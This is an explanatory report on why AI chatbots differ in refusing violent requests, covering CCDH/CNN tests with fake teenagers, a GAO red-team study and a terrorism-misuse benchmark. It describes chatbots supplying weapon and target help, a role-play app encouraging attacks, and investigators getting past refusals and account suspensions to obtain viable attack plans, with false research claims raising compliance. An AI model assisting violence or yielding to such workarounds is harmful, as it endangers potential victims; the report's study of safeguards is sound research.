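# Why AI chatbots differ in refusing violent requests: engagement incentives, compliance training and developers' safeguards

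## What uneven refusal means and how a chatbot comes to refuse

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer written messages in ordinary language. People ask them for help with many things, including homework and divorce, and a few ask for help with violence. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both forbid that use and train their systems to refuse such requests. In practice, some chatbots refuse most of them and others refuse almost none.

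In late 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning non-profit, and the broadcaster CNN posed as teenagers planning attacks and found that ten popular chatbots differed widely in how often they helped. Claude helped in 31% of its replies, according to Voronoi, a data-graphics site. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, helped in all of its replies and Meta AI in 97%. These figures describe the chatbots as they were that winter, and Google and OpenAI say they have since introduced new models, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.

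Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), argues that if a company builds a system to comply, "maximize engagement, and never say no", it will "eventually comply with the ...", as Greenberg reports in *8 Out of 10 AI Chatbots Can Assist in Planning Violent Attacks*. CTech's *AI safety under fire as chatbots provide violent guidance* also quotes his view that the technology to prevent the harm already exists and that companies lack the will to put safety ahead of speed and profit. CCDH campaigns on this claim in its petition *AI platforms must stop harming people*. That doesn't make the claim wrong, but it is a good reason to treat it as a hypothesis and look for ways to test it.

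Ahmed's explanation predicts that chatbots will comply, but CCDH found that some complied more than others. All ten products come from companies that want customers, so if the wish to please users explains the results, it has to be much stronger at Perplexity than at Anthropic, and someone has to show that it is. Ahmed's sentence also combines two different aims, doing what users ask and keeping them around. A search tool can comply with a request without engaging the user for long, and a companion app (a chatbot sold as a friend or character) can hold someone's attention for hours without being very useful.

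### Refusing, helping and the replies in between

A refusal is a reply that declines the request and does not supply what the user asked for. Assistance is a reply that supplies usable help, even if it comes with warnings. Assistance therefore includes what researchers call hedged compliance, in which a chatbot opens with a refusal or a warning and then provides the content anyway. Chatbots often do this. In CCDH's test, Microsoft's Copilot said it needed to be careful and then gave detailed advice about rifles, according to Security Management. A quick reader, or a crude scoring program that searches for apologetic phrases, could count that reply as a refusal.

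Discouragement goes further than refusal: the chatbot recognises violent intent and tries to talk the user out of it. Chatbots don't always do both. By Greenberg's figures, Claude refused in 68% of its replies and discouraged the user in 76%, so in at least about 8% it tried to dissuade the user without refusing. Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, yet CTech lists it among the chatbots that made no meaningful attempt at prevention. Anyone ranking chatbots by safety therefore has to decide which of the two behaviours to measure.

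Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A test made up entirely of dangerous requests cannot detect it, because a chatbot that refused every message would be useless but still get a perfect score.

### Why a harmless question is hard to judge

Parents, new pupils, electricians and people who need to know where the ramps are might all ask a chatbot for a map of the local high school. Someone planning an attack might ask for one too. This is a dual-use request, which is harmless from most people and dangerous from a few, so the right response depends on context. Security Management reports that ChatGPT gave high school campus maps to testers who had shown an interest in school violence.

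A calculation with made-up numbers illustrates the difficulty. Suppose one in 100,000 people asking for a school map means harm, and a very good screening program catches 99% of dangerous requests while wrongly stopping 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it will almost always stop the one dangerous person, but it will also stop about 1,000 harmless people, such as parents and electricians. Now suppose the program screens only people who have just written admiringly about a school shooting, and one in ten of them means harm. Out of 100 such people, it will stop about ten dangerous ones and one harmless one. The request and the program's accuracy are the same in both cases, and the results differ only because of what came earlier in the conversation.

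OpenAI likewise says of its own training that a request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something quite different after earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. Using those signs is hard because they may be many messages back. The company has admitted that its safeguards work more reliably in short conversations than in long ones, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. People also give false reasons for their requests. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's earlier test of ChatGPT, described in its *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, testers easily got past refusals by claiming an innocent purpose.

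So developers can reasonably cite the base rates to defend answering a bare request for a map. That defense is much weaker when the user has already made the purpose clear, as CCDH's testers did with the clues they planted.

### One message on its way through a product

"The chatbot" can mean the model, which is the trained language system that produces the text, or the product, which is the model plus everything the company has put around it. Suppose a teenager who has been writing about revenge on classmates now asks for the school map.

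Before a user sends any message, the company decides who may open an account, what it asks about age, and whom it bans. The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested ChatGPT in 2025 and found no effective age check at sign-up. OpenAI has since added controls that let parents link their account to a teenager's and adjust the teenager's settings. Governments are starting to make some of these decisions themselves. In June 2026 the British government announced measures under which chatbots must keep children away from sexually explicit features and check ages effectively enough to enforce that, according to the law firm CMS (2026). The measures concern sex, not violence, but an age check would let a company apply stricter limits of any kind to a 13-year-old.

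The system prompt comes next. It is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words. The operator, the company that runs the product, writes it. The operator may be the model's developer or a customer who rents the model. For instance, Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* calls My AI a ChatGPT wrapper, which would put Snapchat in charge of the instructions and OpenAI in charge of the model. Developers keep some control over their customers, though the customers still do much of the daily safety work. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* advises companies that build on Claude to store an identifier with each request and to consider giving each user one, so that they can trace misuse. It also warns that they can lose access if they break Anthropic's rules.

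A separate program called an input filter may then screen the message. At Anthropic, the filter is often another copy of Claude with special instructions or extra training, according to the company's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Several filters can run at once, each looking for one type of violation. When one flags something, the system can steer the answer by adding instructions to the system prompt on the spot or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the model from answering. Whoever runs the filter also sets how sensitive it is, and the arithmetic from the school-map example applies to that choice too. Anthropic says the main difficulties include limiting enforcement against harmless content and the computing power needed to screen trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

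Only now does the model compose a reply. The developer controls this step, through training that finished before the teenager ever logged in.

A request for a map will probably also trigger a web search. The operator decides whether the product has search and what it may show, but doesn't control everything that comes back. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* explains that outside search providers influence the order of some sources, and that ChatGPT may leave out websites containing, among other things, instructions for violence. A school's own campus map is very unlikely to be blocked, so a model with search can produce it even if the model knows nothing about the school.

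Whoever runs the product also controls the output filter, which can screen the finished reply. But in an exchange that Gizmodo describes, the companion app Character.AI displayed its filter notice after the harmful reply had appeared.

Last, people may review the conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives the fullest account of this step. Automated tools flag a conversation, and trained reviewers read it in context and can close the account and any others the same person holds. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company notifies the police. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes the reviewers as a small team. Their work mostly comes too late to change the reply, so a tester who records only replies will miss it. The chatbot's score will be the same whether or not its owner bans the testers' accounts.

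These descriptions come from the companies themselves. They establish that the layers exist, but not how well the layers work, because they don't include figures for how often any step catches a dangerous message.

### How training teaches a model to refuse

A developer first trains a language model on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting it until it is good at predicting what comes next. At that stage, the model doesn't reliably refuse requests or even answer questions. Given a question, it may continue with three more, because lists of questions are common in its training text. The developer then shapes how the model answers users through further training, called post-training.

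The developer usually starts by training the model to imitate good answers to sample requests, written by people or other models. Next, the model produces several answers to one request, raters pick the better ones, and the developer trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices. The reward model can score far more answers than any group of people could read. The developer uses these scores as rewards, repeatedly adjusting the original model so that its answers score higher.

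What the model learns from this depends on which answers score highly. If raters mostly prefer answers that do what the user asked, the training makes the model more obliging. This is called compliance training or helpfulness tuning. Safety fine-tuning uses the same method on requests where the good answer is a refusal, or an answer with the dangerous part left out. OpenAI, for example, says it trains its models to refuse to give instructions or help with planning that could meaningfully enable violence, but wants them to still discuss violence as history or news. The training can also discourage refusals. Anthropic worked with ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, partly to stop Claude from withdrawing entirely from conversations about self-harm.

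Anthropic says that when its staff find harmful answers, they can change the reward model used in training or the system prompt of a model already in use. A new system prompt takes effect immediately, but only in the products that use it. Changing the reward model takes longer because the developer must then train with it, but the change reaches every product that uses the resulting model, including other companies' products.

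Developers also write behaviour specifications, which describe how they want their models to behave. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to be exceptionally helpful and also honest, thoughtful and caring, and says openly that commercial success pays for the company's research. Anthropic also uses the document to train later models, so in its case the written rules and the training are partly the same thing, and their effects will be hard to tell apart.

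### Five explanations and how to tell them apart

There are at least five reasons why one chatbot might help where another refuses:

- Compliance training: the developer rewarded doing what the user asks more strongly than it trained refusal, and the habit carries over to dangerous requests.
- Engagement goals: the company wants people to stay and come back, refusals drive them off, and so the design drifts towards saying yes.
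- Weak reading of context: the model would refuse an openly violent request but fails to connect an ordinary-looking one with what the user wrote earlier.
- The product around the model: similar models end up behaving differently because their system prompts, filters, search tools and account rules differ.
- Different written rules: developers have drawn the line in different places, and each chatbot more or less follows its own developer's line.

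Several of these explanations could be true together, but they make different predictions. If compliance training explains the gap, varying only the amount of it across copies of one model should change the refusal rate. If the product explains the gap, the same model should refuse at different rates when testers reach it directly and when they use the public app. Written rules can explain the gap only if they differ on the requests in question. If a developer's rules forbid exactly what its chatbot did, something else caused the behavior.

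Researchers can easily test the effect of context by sending the same request with and without the earlier signs of intent. Hedged compliance is harder to explain by missed context. Copilot had evidently detected some sign of danger when it opened its reply with a note of caution, but it still gave the advice.

Engagement is the hardest of the five to identify because it is a motive, and would have to act through one of the other routes, such as what the raters reward or how sensitive the filters are. Good evidence would be an experiment in which training a chatbot to increase return visits made it refuse less often, or a company record of someone loosening a safeguard to keep users.

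Comparing one release with the next doesn't show which of the five explanations is right. CCDH slides published by Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union site, compare two OpenAI models on questions about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drugs. GPT-5 gave harmful content in 53% of responses and GPT-4 in 43%. GPT-5 also offered a follow-up in 99% of cases, against 9% for GPT-4. These results look like an effect of engagement incentives, but OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 with a new approach to answering, called "safe completions", and had presumably changed much else between the two models. Almost any of the five explanations could therefore account for the results.

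Several kinds of evidence bear on how chatbots handle violent requests. Some testers have used the products as the public does, while others have sent prompts straight to the models, bypassing most of what the products add around them. Theorists have worked out when helpfulness, engagement and safety can be expected to conflict. Some experiments change one part of training at a time, and others vary the system prompt, the filters or the search tool. Other studies examine what happens when developers optimise for users' approval or attention. Some developers' written rules are public, so researchers can compare them with what the models do. Company records, lawsuits and the histories of actual attacks are messier evidence, but they are the most likely to show what a company knew and what it chose to do about it.

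## Tests on chatbots as the public uses them

The simplest way to find out what a chatbot will do for someone planning violence is to open an ordinary account, pose as that person and record the replies. This is a good measure of what the public can get from the whole product, including its system prompt, filters and search tool. But it is poor at explaining why the chatbot gave a particular answer, because the tester can't see which of those parts shaped it.

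CCDH and CNN tested chatbots as the public uses them in November and December 2025, and CCDH published the results in March 2026 as *Killer Apps*. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, ran another such test in spring 2026 and released its results that November. The findings appear at first to conflict. CCDH found a wide gap between the best and worst chatbots, while GAO got attack plans from all four it tried, including Claude, which had done best in CCDH's test.

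### How CCDH and CNN ran their test

The testers posed as two 13-year-old boys. highplainsdem (2026), in *'Happy (and safe) shooting!' AI chatbots helped teen users plan violence*, reposted the opening of CNN's report, where the boys are named Daniel, in the United States, and Liam, in Europe. Hart (2026), in *Chatbots encouraged 'teens' to plan shootings in study*, counts 18 scenarios, nine in the United States and nine in Ireland. They covered school shootings and stabbings, assassinations of politicians, the killing of a healthcare executive, and politically or religiously motivated bombings. The ten products were ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, Perplexity, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, Snapchat's My AI, and the companion apps Character.AI and Replika.

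The conversations followed a set order in which the boy showed clear signs of mental distress, then brought up past acts of violence, and finally asked about targets and weapons. According to ASIS International, the professional body that publishes Security Management, the testers planted clues in the form of racist remarks, antisemitic ideas, political grievances, and the vocabulary of incels, an online subculture of men who blame women for their own lack of sex. CCDH's testers made these warning signs obvious, whereas someone trying to get past a safeguard would hide the purpose of a question. Their results therefore show how chatbots respond when the warning signs are in plain view and the user makes very little effort.

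IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* gives the total as 720 replies. That is 72 for each product, or four for each scenario.

It is less clear what age the accounts gave. Engadget and IBTimes UK describe them all as accounts of 13-year-olds. But Anthropic requires Claude's users to be at least 18, so the testers very likely had to state a higher age there, and on any other product closed to young teenagers. If so, a special mode for children can't explain why Claude refused so often, because Anthropic would have taken the user for an adult. Companies that do admit 13-year-olds may apply stricter limits to children's accounts, in which case an adult asking the same things would have got even more help.

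### How the testers scored a reply

CCDH scored each reply on whether the chatbot had assisted or refused, and separately on whether it had recognised the user's intentions and tried to discourage them.

Assistance meant giving the user information they could act on. CCDH's slides, published by Better Internet for Kids, list the main kinds: where to buy weapons near a given place, which weapons to choose, and maps and layouts of schools and political offices. Replies that hedged but still complied also counted. *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*, a post on the blog Collecting My Thoughts that reproduces CCDH's key findings, lists Copilot's cautious reply about rifles as an example of assistance.

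AI Productivity's *Study* gives averages of 75.8% assistance and 18.9% refusal across all ten products. The remaining 38 replies, about 5%, neither assisted nor refused. They might be vague answers or changes of subject.

Whether an answer is "actionable" is a judgement, and people will disagree about easier-to-find material, such as the public address of a politician's office. For judgements like this, researchers usually have two people score the same answers and publish how often they agree. CCDH's key findings don't include this figure. A scorer who counted fewer answers as actionable would have reported lower assistance rates, perhaps much lower for some products. But scoring could only have created a gap as large as the one between Perplexity and Claude if the scorer had applied different standards to the two products.

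### What each chatbot did

The table combines CCDH's key findings with the figures for ChatGPT (61%) and Claude (31%) from Harici's *AI chatbots including ChatGPT and DeepSeek helped users plan violent attacks*. Each "at most" figure follows from the same chatbot's other score, because a reply can't count as both assistance and refusal.

| Chatbot | Assistance | Refusal | Discouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
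| Perplexity | 100% | 0% | Not reliable |
| Meta AI | 97% | At most 3% | Not reliable |
| Character.AI | Over 50% | Under 50% | Not reliable; encouraged violence in 7 cases |
| Copilot | Over 50% | Under 50% | Not reliable |
| DeepSeek | Over 50% | Under 50% | Occasional |
| Gemini | Over 50% | Under 50% | Not reliable |
| Replika | Over 50% | Under 50% | Not reliable |
| ChatGPT | 61% | At most 39% | Occasional |
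| My AI | At most 46% | 54% | Not reliable |
| Claude | 31% | 68% | 76% |

"Over 50%" understates how often the five chatbots in the middle assisted. Character.AI, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Replika together assisted in at least 305 of their 360 replies, or about 85%. This follows from the overall average of 75.8%, which means that about 546 of all 720 replies gave assistance. Perplexity, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Claude account for 208 of those, and My AI for at most 33. Harici names ChatGPT among the chatbots most willing to comply, but its rate of 61% was well below the average.

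Refusals were even more concentrated, with Claude and My AI producing 88 of about 136. The other eight products refused in only about 8% of their replies. Engadget reports that the chatbots discouraged users from violence in an average of 12% of replies, or about 86, and Claude alone gave 55 of those. The other nine did so in about one reply in twenty. Claude's refusals also often included the number of a crisis line or suicide-prevention service, according to ASIS International.

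Most of the ten products helped nearly every time, ChatGPT helped in most replies, and two, from Anthropic and Snapchat, refused more often than not. Ahmed's explanation, that companies build systems to comply and never say no, fits the large group but doesn't explain why those two differed. Snapchat's result also fits poorly with the view that the pursuit of engagement is to blame. The company depends on advertising, and therefore on its users' attention, yet its chatbot refused more often than ChatGPT did. Perplexity, which is mainly a tool for looking things up, assisted every time.

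The user's country made almost no difference. Gizmodo reports that the US accounts got help 76% of the time and a refusal 20% of the time. Subtracting the US results from the totals gives about 76% and 18% for the Irish accounts. These results show no sign of stricter safeguards for Europeans.

Character.AI was the only chatbot that encouraged users to commit violence. Its users talk to role-playing characters, and in seven cases a character encouraged an attack. One suggested using a gun on the chief executive of a health insurance company, and another suggested beating up a politician. Hart reports that in six of the seven cases Character.AI also helped with the planning. DeepSeek ended its advice on rifles with "Happy (and safe) shooting!" The phrase is grotesque in context, but it reads like a pleasantry for a hunter, and CCDH did not count it as encouragement.

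Role-playing apps are meant to have characters play along with users, even angry ones, so this finding may have a different cause from the rest. A chatbot might supply a map because its training rewarded useful answers, whereas supplying a threat in a teasing tone is more like staying in character. The company told CNN that its app carries prominent disclaimers and that the conversations are fictional. But disclaimers don't resolve the concern about the six cases, because advice about a real target works just as well when a fictional character gives it.

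### How much of the ranking could be chance

Chatbots generate replies partly at random, so a chatbot can refuse a question once and answer it the next time. CCDH could also have chosen different scenarios. With only 72 replies per product, both the randomness and the choice of scenarios can noticeably affect the results.

Claude refused in 68% of its 72 replies, so its true refusal rate on questions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%. That range comes from the usual formula for the margin of error on a percentage, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share observed and n is the number of replies. Using 1.96 gives a margin that covers the true rate about 95% of the time. For Claude, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32/72), or about 11 percentage points.

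The 72 replies aren't independent, though that calculation treats them as if they were. They come in groups of four that share a scenario, and a chatbot that gives advice on one question about a school shooting will probably give advice on the next. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ (rho) measures how alike the replies within a group are, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.5, which is only a guess, the multiplier is 2.5. The 72 replies then carry as much information as 29 independent ones, and the margin grows to about 17 points. If the replies within each group were identical, there would in effect be 18 observations and a margin of about 22 points.

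Hart counts 18 scenarios, while Euronews (2026) and AI Productivity count nine, probably because each attack had an American and an Irish version. If the chatbots answered both versions in much the same way, the number of separate situations is closer to nine.

A comparison between two chatbots has a wider margin than either figure alone, because luck could have affected both. Here are the comparisons that matter most, in percentage points:

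| Comparison | Gap | Margin if replies are independent | Margin if ρ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude refused more than My AI | 14 | 16 | 25 |
| ChatGPT assisted more than Claude | 30 | 15 | 24 |
| Meta AI assisted more than ChatGPT | 36 | 12 | 19 |

Claude's lead over My AI in refusing could therefore be due to chance, even on the more generous assumption. The difference between Perplexity and Meta AI is only two replies, too small to be meaningful. The larger differences are reliable: Claude helped less than ChatGPT, and ChatGPT helped less than Meta AI or Perplexity. Claude also clearly discouraged users more often than the rest did (76% against about 5%).

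The finding on encouragement also holds up, even though it rests on only seven cases. If all ten products were equally likely to encourage violence, and the cases were independent, the chance of all seven coming from the same product would be about one in a million.

CCDH's headline finding, that eight in ten chatbots typically assist would-be attackers, is less robust than it sounds because it depends on a threshold of half of all replies, and My AI fell just below it. If all of My AI's replies that weren't refusals were assistance, assisting in four more replies would have raised the figure to nine in ten.

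These margins are probably somewhat wider than necessary for comparing chatbots, because every product faced the same scenarios. A researcher with the individual replies could compare the chatbots scenario by scenario, which would remove the effect of some scenarios being harder than others. But no formula accounts for the possibility that CCDH's scenarios happened to suit one developer's safeguards better than another's.

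### What the critics say

OpenAI called the study "flawed and misleading". Gizmodo took the findings seriously but thought them limited in scope and statistical rigour. The sample size is one problem. A bigger one for explaining the results is that all 18 scenarios involved a user planning violence. None involved an ordinary teenager asking about hunting rifles or school buildings, so the refusals alone don't show whether Claude recognised signs of violent intent or tends to refuse anything to do with weapons. Its discouragement is better evidence that it recognised the intent, since a chatbot has to do that before it can argue against it.

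For the chatbots that helped, too, the study has no answers to the same practical questions without the clues. It therefore can't show whether Perplexity, for example, failed to detect the clues or would not have refused anyway.

None of this makes the central finding misleading. ChatGPT did give campus maps to a user who had shown an interest in school violence, and a larger sample wouldn't change that. A better objection, to the coverage rather than the study, is that people may read 61% as the chance that ChatGPT will help any real attacker. CCDH measured a rate across its own scripts, and nobody knows how closely real attackers' conversations resemble them.

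Google objected that the testers had used "an older model that no longer powers Gemini", according to a spokesperson quoted in The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026). That is a good reason not to treat the figures as a guide to Gemini today, but it doesn't cast doubt on them as a record of what Google was offering teenagers in late 2025. Companies can make this reply to almost any test by outsiders, because they replace models every few months and studies take months to publish.

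Google also said that Gemini gave nothing actionable beyond what people could find in a library or on the open web. This is the most serious objection, because it is largely true of what CCDH counted. Schools publish maps, and shops list their addresses. If the aim is to measure how much danger a chatbot adds, a reply that saves someone two minutes of searching adds very little.

This objection has two problems. First, unlike a library, a chatbot has the boy's account of whom he hates in the same conversation as his request, and most people would expect a librarian who had just heard that account to stop helping. Second, the objection concerns how much harm an answer does, while the question here is why chatbots differ. The information was equally available to all ten companies' products, yet Claude refused most of the time.

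CCDH, which campaigns for tighter control of technology companies, chose the scenarios, set the threshold for the headline and presented the results. Its web summary, reposted in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, links the findings directly to a school shooting in Canada. CCDH therefore has an incentive to pick scenarios that make chatbots look bad. That bias would tend to push all the numbers up, however, and it is harder to see how it would favour Anthropic over Microsoft or Google. It is also somewhat reassuring that CNN was involved and that Meta, after seeing the results, said it had fixed "the issue identified" and did not deny that there was one.

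### What changed after the fixes

Several companies told CNN that the test was already out of date. Google and OpenAI pointed to their new models. According to Hart, Meta had made a fix that it didn't specify, and Microsoft said new safety features had improved Copilot's responses.

Only Google described retesting its chatbot. According to The Star, Google's internal review found that the current model "responded appropriately to the vast majority of prompts". That would be a large improvement for a chatbot that had assisted in more than half of its replies, but it is hard to compare with CCDH's figure. Google gave no percentage, and it seems to have judged answers by whether they went beyond what is available on the open web. That standard is much easier to meet than CCDH's and would allow a chatbot to provide a school map, which CCDH's would not.

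Improvement isn't guaranteed, either. CCDH's researchers wondered whether Claude would do as well again, because Anthropic had rolled back a longstanding safety pledge after the test ended. The rollback isn't evidence that Claude's replies changed, but its score, like Gemini's, comes from tests in a single winter.

Outsiders have since tested some of the same products in other ways. Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, interviews Mackenzie Rice of the Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand. The foundation's Elevate benchmark tested 11 chatbots for the risk that they would draw an aggrieved user towards extremism. This is closer to CCDH's question about encouragement than to its question about maps and weapons, so the benchmark can't show whether the fixes worked. Some months after CCDH's tests,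 GAO's investigators did ask three of the same products for help with attacks, but they used very different methods.

### GAO's test

Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, requested the GAO study. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that investigators consulted experts and then chose two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They used usage statistics to pick the four most popular chatbots as of April 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario. Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, adds that the investigators posed as ordinary users.

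The safeguards on all four chatbots worked at first. They responded to the investigators' prompts in ways that included denying requests, removing information and suspending accounts. The investigators then got around them using what GAO calls common techniques, and each chatbot produced a plan in under 12 hours. The plans named targets and methods, and three of the four suggested when to attack.

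GAO also checked whether the chatbots' plans were viable, which CCDH had not done. Its investigators did their own research, carried out surveillance and consulted experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad, and concluded that the plans were viable, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

GAO accepts that the information wasn't new, but says the chatbots put it together in hours instead of weeks or months. This doesn't apply to every item on CCDH's list, because a single map requires no assembly. But it shows that selecting and organising public information can make it more dangerous, so Google's defence that the information is on the open web weakens as a conversation gets longer.

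GAO labels the chatbots Platform A to Platform D and does not disclose which one produced which plan. ABC News reports that GAO cut specific results and model details from the public version to prevent misuse, but gave the companies their findings on request. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) notes that the summary contains no separate statements from the four companies.

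Readers could not have ranked the chatbots even if they had known their names. The investigators tested each chatbot only once, and a single success is compatible with almost any underlying success rate. They also gave different chatbots different tasks. If one of the two chatbots that planned a bombing had taken longer than one of the two that planned an attack on the grid, either the chatbot or the subject might have been the reason.

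GAO's investigators succeeded in all four runs, so a determined person as capable as they are probably has a better than even chance of success each time. If the chance were only even, the probability of four successes in four runs would be 1 in 16. GAO warns that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience, and a frightened or impulsive teenager may be far less good at this than a federal investigator.

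The four companies told GAO that they test their systems continually, use several layers of security and have strengthened their safeguards since the spring. Bot Mutiny reports that on 30 October 2026, nearly three weeks before GAO's release, OpenAI announced new limits on what ChatGPT will tell people about violence and weapons. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's information technology and cybersecurity audits, remained concerned. "In its current state, this technology can be dangerous," he told reporters.

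### Why effort makes the chatbots look alike

CCDH's testers made plain requests and recorded the responses, while GAO's investigators kept trying after a chatbot refused. That difference is probably enough to explain why CCDH found large gaps between chatbots and GAO found none.

A rough calculation shows how repeated attempts could narrow the gap between chatbots. Suppose each attempt has the same chance of success as a reply in CCDH's test: 61% for ChatGPT and 31% for Claude. After five attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 99% for ChatGPT and 84% for Claude. After ten, it would be nearly 100% and 98%. Claude would still refuse about twice as often as it helped, but this would make little difference to a user who kept trying and needed only one success.

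The assumptions are crude. Attempts aren't independent, because a chatbot that has just refused may keep refusing for the rest of the conversation. GAO's requests were far more serious than most of CCDH's, so a plain request was presumably less likely to succeed, though GAO's techniques would have raised the chance again. CCDH didn't test Grok, and the other chatbots may have been running newer models by the spring. Still, any safeguard that sometimes fails will tend to fail eventually against a person who can easily keep trying.

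It therefore matters how many times a user can try. In the same calculation, a user reliably locked out of Claude after two attempts would have a 52% chance of success, compared with 98% after ten. Account suspensions are meant to impose such a limit, but they work only if the user can't open another account. GAO's investigators finished their plans even though suspensions were among the safeguards they triggered. Every extra hour does give a company's reviewers more chance to notice, which is of some help outside a test.

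The first reply also matters more than GAO's result might suggest, because some people who ask a chatbot about violence are ambivalent or only briefly angry, and will not spend hours working around a refusal. Going by CCDH's test, they would hear an argument against the idea from Claude and get an answer from Perplexity. Nobody has measured what share of would-be attackers would persist after a refusal.

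The two studies partly support Ahmed's claim that the technology to prevent the harm already exists and that companies lack only the will to use it. CCDH's strongest evidence is Claude, whose record, the group argues, proves that effective safety mechanisms exist. They do exist for plain requests from users who have made their purpose obvious, and companies whose chatbots helped such users nearly every time can't easily claim that refusing was impossible. But GAO's investigators obtained a viable plan from four chatbots, including Claude. In the spring of 2026, even the company that had done most to make its chatbot refuse had no working solution for persistent users, and more willingness alone would not have given it one.

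## Tests on models reached directly, developer by developer

Some researchers skip the public app and send their questions through the model's programming interface (API), which businesses use to build their own software on the model. A short program can send thousands of questions this way, each in a new conversation, and can change a single word from one question to the next. This makes it much easier to find out what affects a model's answers.

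Direct testing is less realistic because it leaves out the app's system prompt, search tool, age rules and account bans. Some screening may remain, because developers can also run filters on the API. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, put 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and found that a filter had blocked about 2% of them. Most direct tests also use only one question per conversation. The API allows longer conversations, but single questions are cheap and easy to score. This choice probably affects the results more than leaving out the app does.

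Claude still ranks at or near the top when models are tested directly, without the developer's app. If its lead in CCDH's test came mainly from Anthropic's app, that lead should shrink in these direct tests.

### A benchmark for terrorist misuse

Tech Against Terrorism is a London non-profit that helps technology companies and governments respond to terrorist activity online. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (July 2026) presents the pilot run of what it calls the first benchmark, or standard set of scored questions, to test for terrorist misuse. Its staff sent nearly 2,500 requests to 27 models, about 90 per model. Four of the models were closed and 23 were open-weight, meaning their developers publish the files so that anyone can run or alter them. Each conversation was one question in English and one answer, and staff did not try again after a refusal.

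The staff also measured whether an answer added anything to public information. They ran equivalent web searches automatically, gathered what a competent person could have found in a similar time, and graded the difference between that and the answer. This method addresses Google's objection to CCDH's test, that the information was already public.

Even by this stricter standard, about a third of the replies gave usable help. The models refused outright in 57% of replies and complied with hedging in another 15%. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the search results, and nine of those gave technically accurate material that someone could act on.

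Two of the 27 models were copies that outsiders had altered to remove the safety training, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Including them lowers the average refusal rates. If every model received the same number of requests, the other 25 refused about 61% of the time.

Claude and Falcon3, a model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with a model from the Chinese company MiniMax close behind. Apart from the stripped copies, the two models from the French company Mistral ranked lowest. With about 90 replies per model, a refusal rate near the average has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, so the top and bottom of the ranking are more informative than the order in the middle, which means little.

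Falcon3's ranking may partly reflect low capability. The Falcon3 models are small, and a benchmark that grades usefulness will give a better score to a model that is too weak to answer well. Tech Against Terrorism wants future tests to score willingness and usefulness separately, which would show whether Falcon3 refuses well or just gives unhelpful answers. Low capability doesn't explain Claude's score, since it was one of the most capable models in the sample.

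Refusal rates varied greatly by subject. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or getting hold of firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security (avoiding detection). Tech Against Terrorism urges developers to extend refusal training beyond the most recognisable threats, which implies that they trained hardest on the questions they expected. That may be right, but knives and gun shops are also legal, everyday subjects, and a developer trying not to refuse legitimate questions from cooks and hunters would loosen the rules there first. That would not explain the low refusal rate for improvised chemical weapons.

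### What a stated purpose changes

The staff wrote three versions of each request with the same technical content. In one the user said they wanted to cause harm, in another they gave no purpose, and in the third they claimed to be a researcher. Compliance was 17% when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher.

The stripped copies make the first of those numbers look worse than it should. If they complied equally often whatever the user said, then the other 25 models complied with about 11% of openly harmful requests and 38% of "research" requests, so claiming a research purpose more than tripled their compliance.

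Tech Against Terrorism treats this as a weakness in how developers have built their safeguards. It is, though most people would want a chatbot to take some account of a user's purpose. Researchers do study terrorism, and a model that ignored what users said about themselves would be useless to them. But an attacker can easily claim to be a researcher, and the model has no way to check, so it can't refuse all the liars without also turning away real researchers. A company could solve this by verifying who its users are, but it would have to build that check into the product, because training can't provide it.

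The models' behaviour is also evidence against the idea that refusal is uneven because the permissive models can't recognise a dangerous subject. The subject was the same in all three versions, but much of the refusal depended on the user announcing a bad intention, which few attackers will do.

### A larger run with a stricter pass mark

In October 2026 Tech Against Terrorism released the results of a second run, which tested more than 130 models on hundreds of requests. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026), some of the prompts began "I am a terrorist and I intend to cause mass harm." Three in five models failed, meaning that they scored below 90 out of 100 or gave at least one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject.

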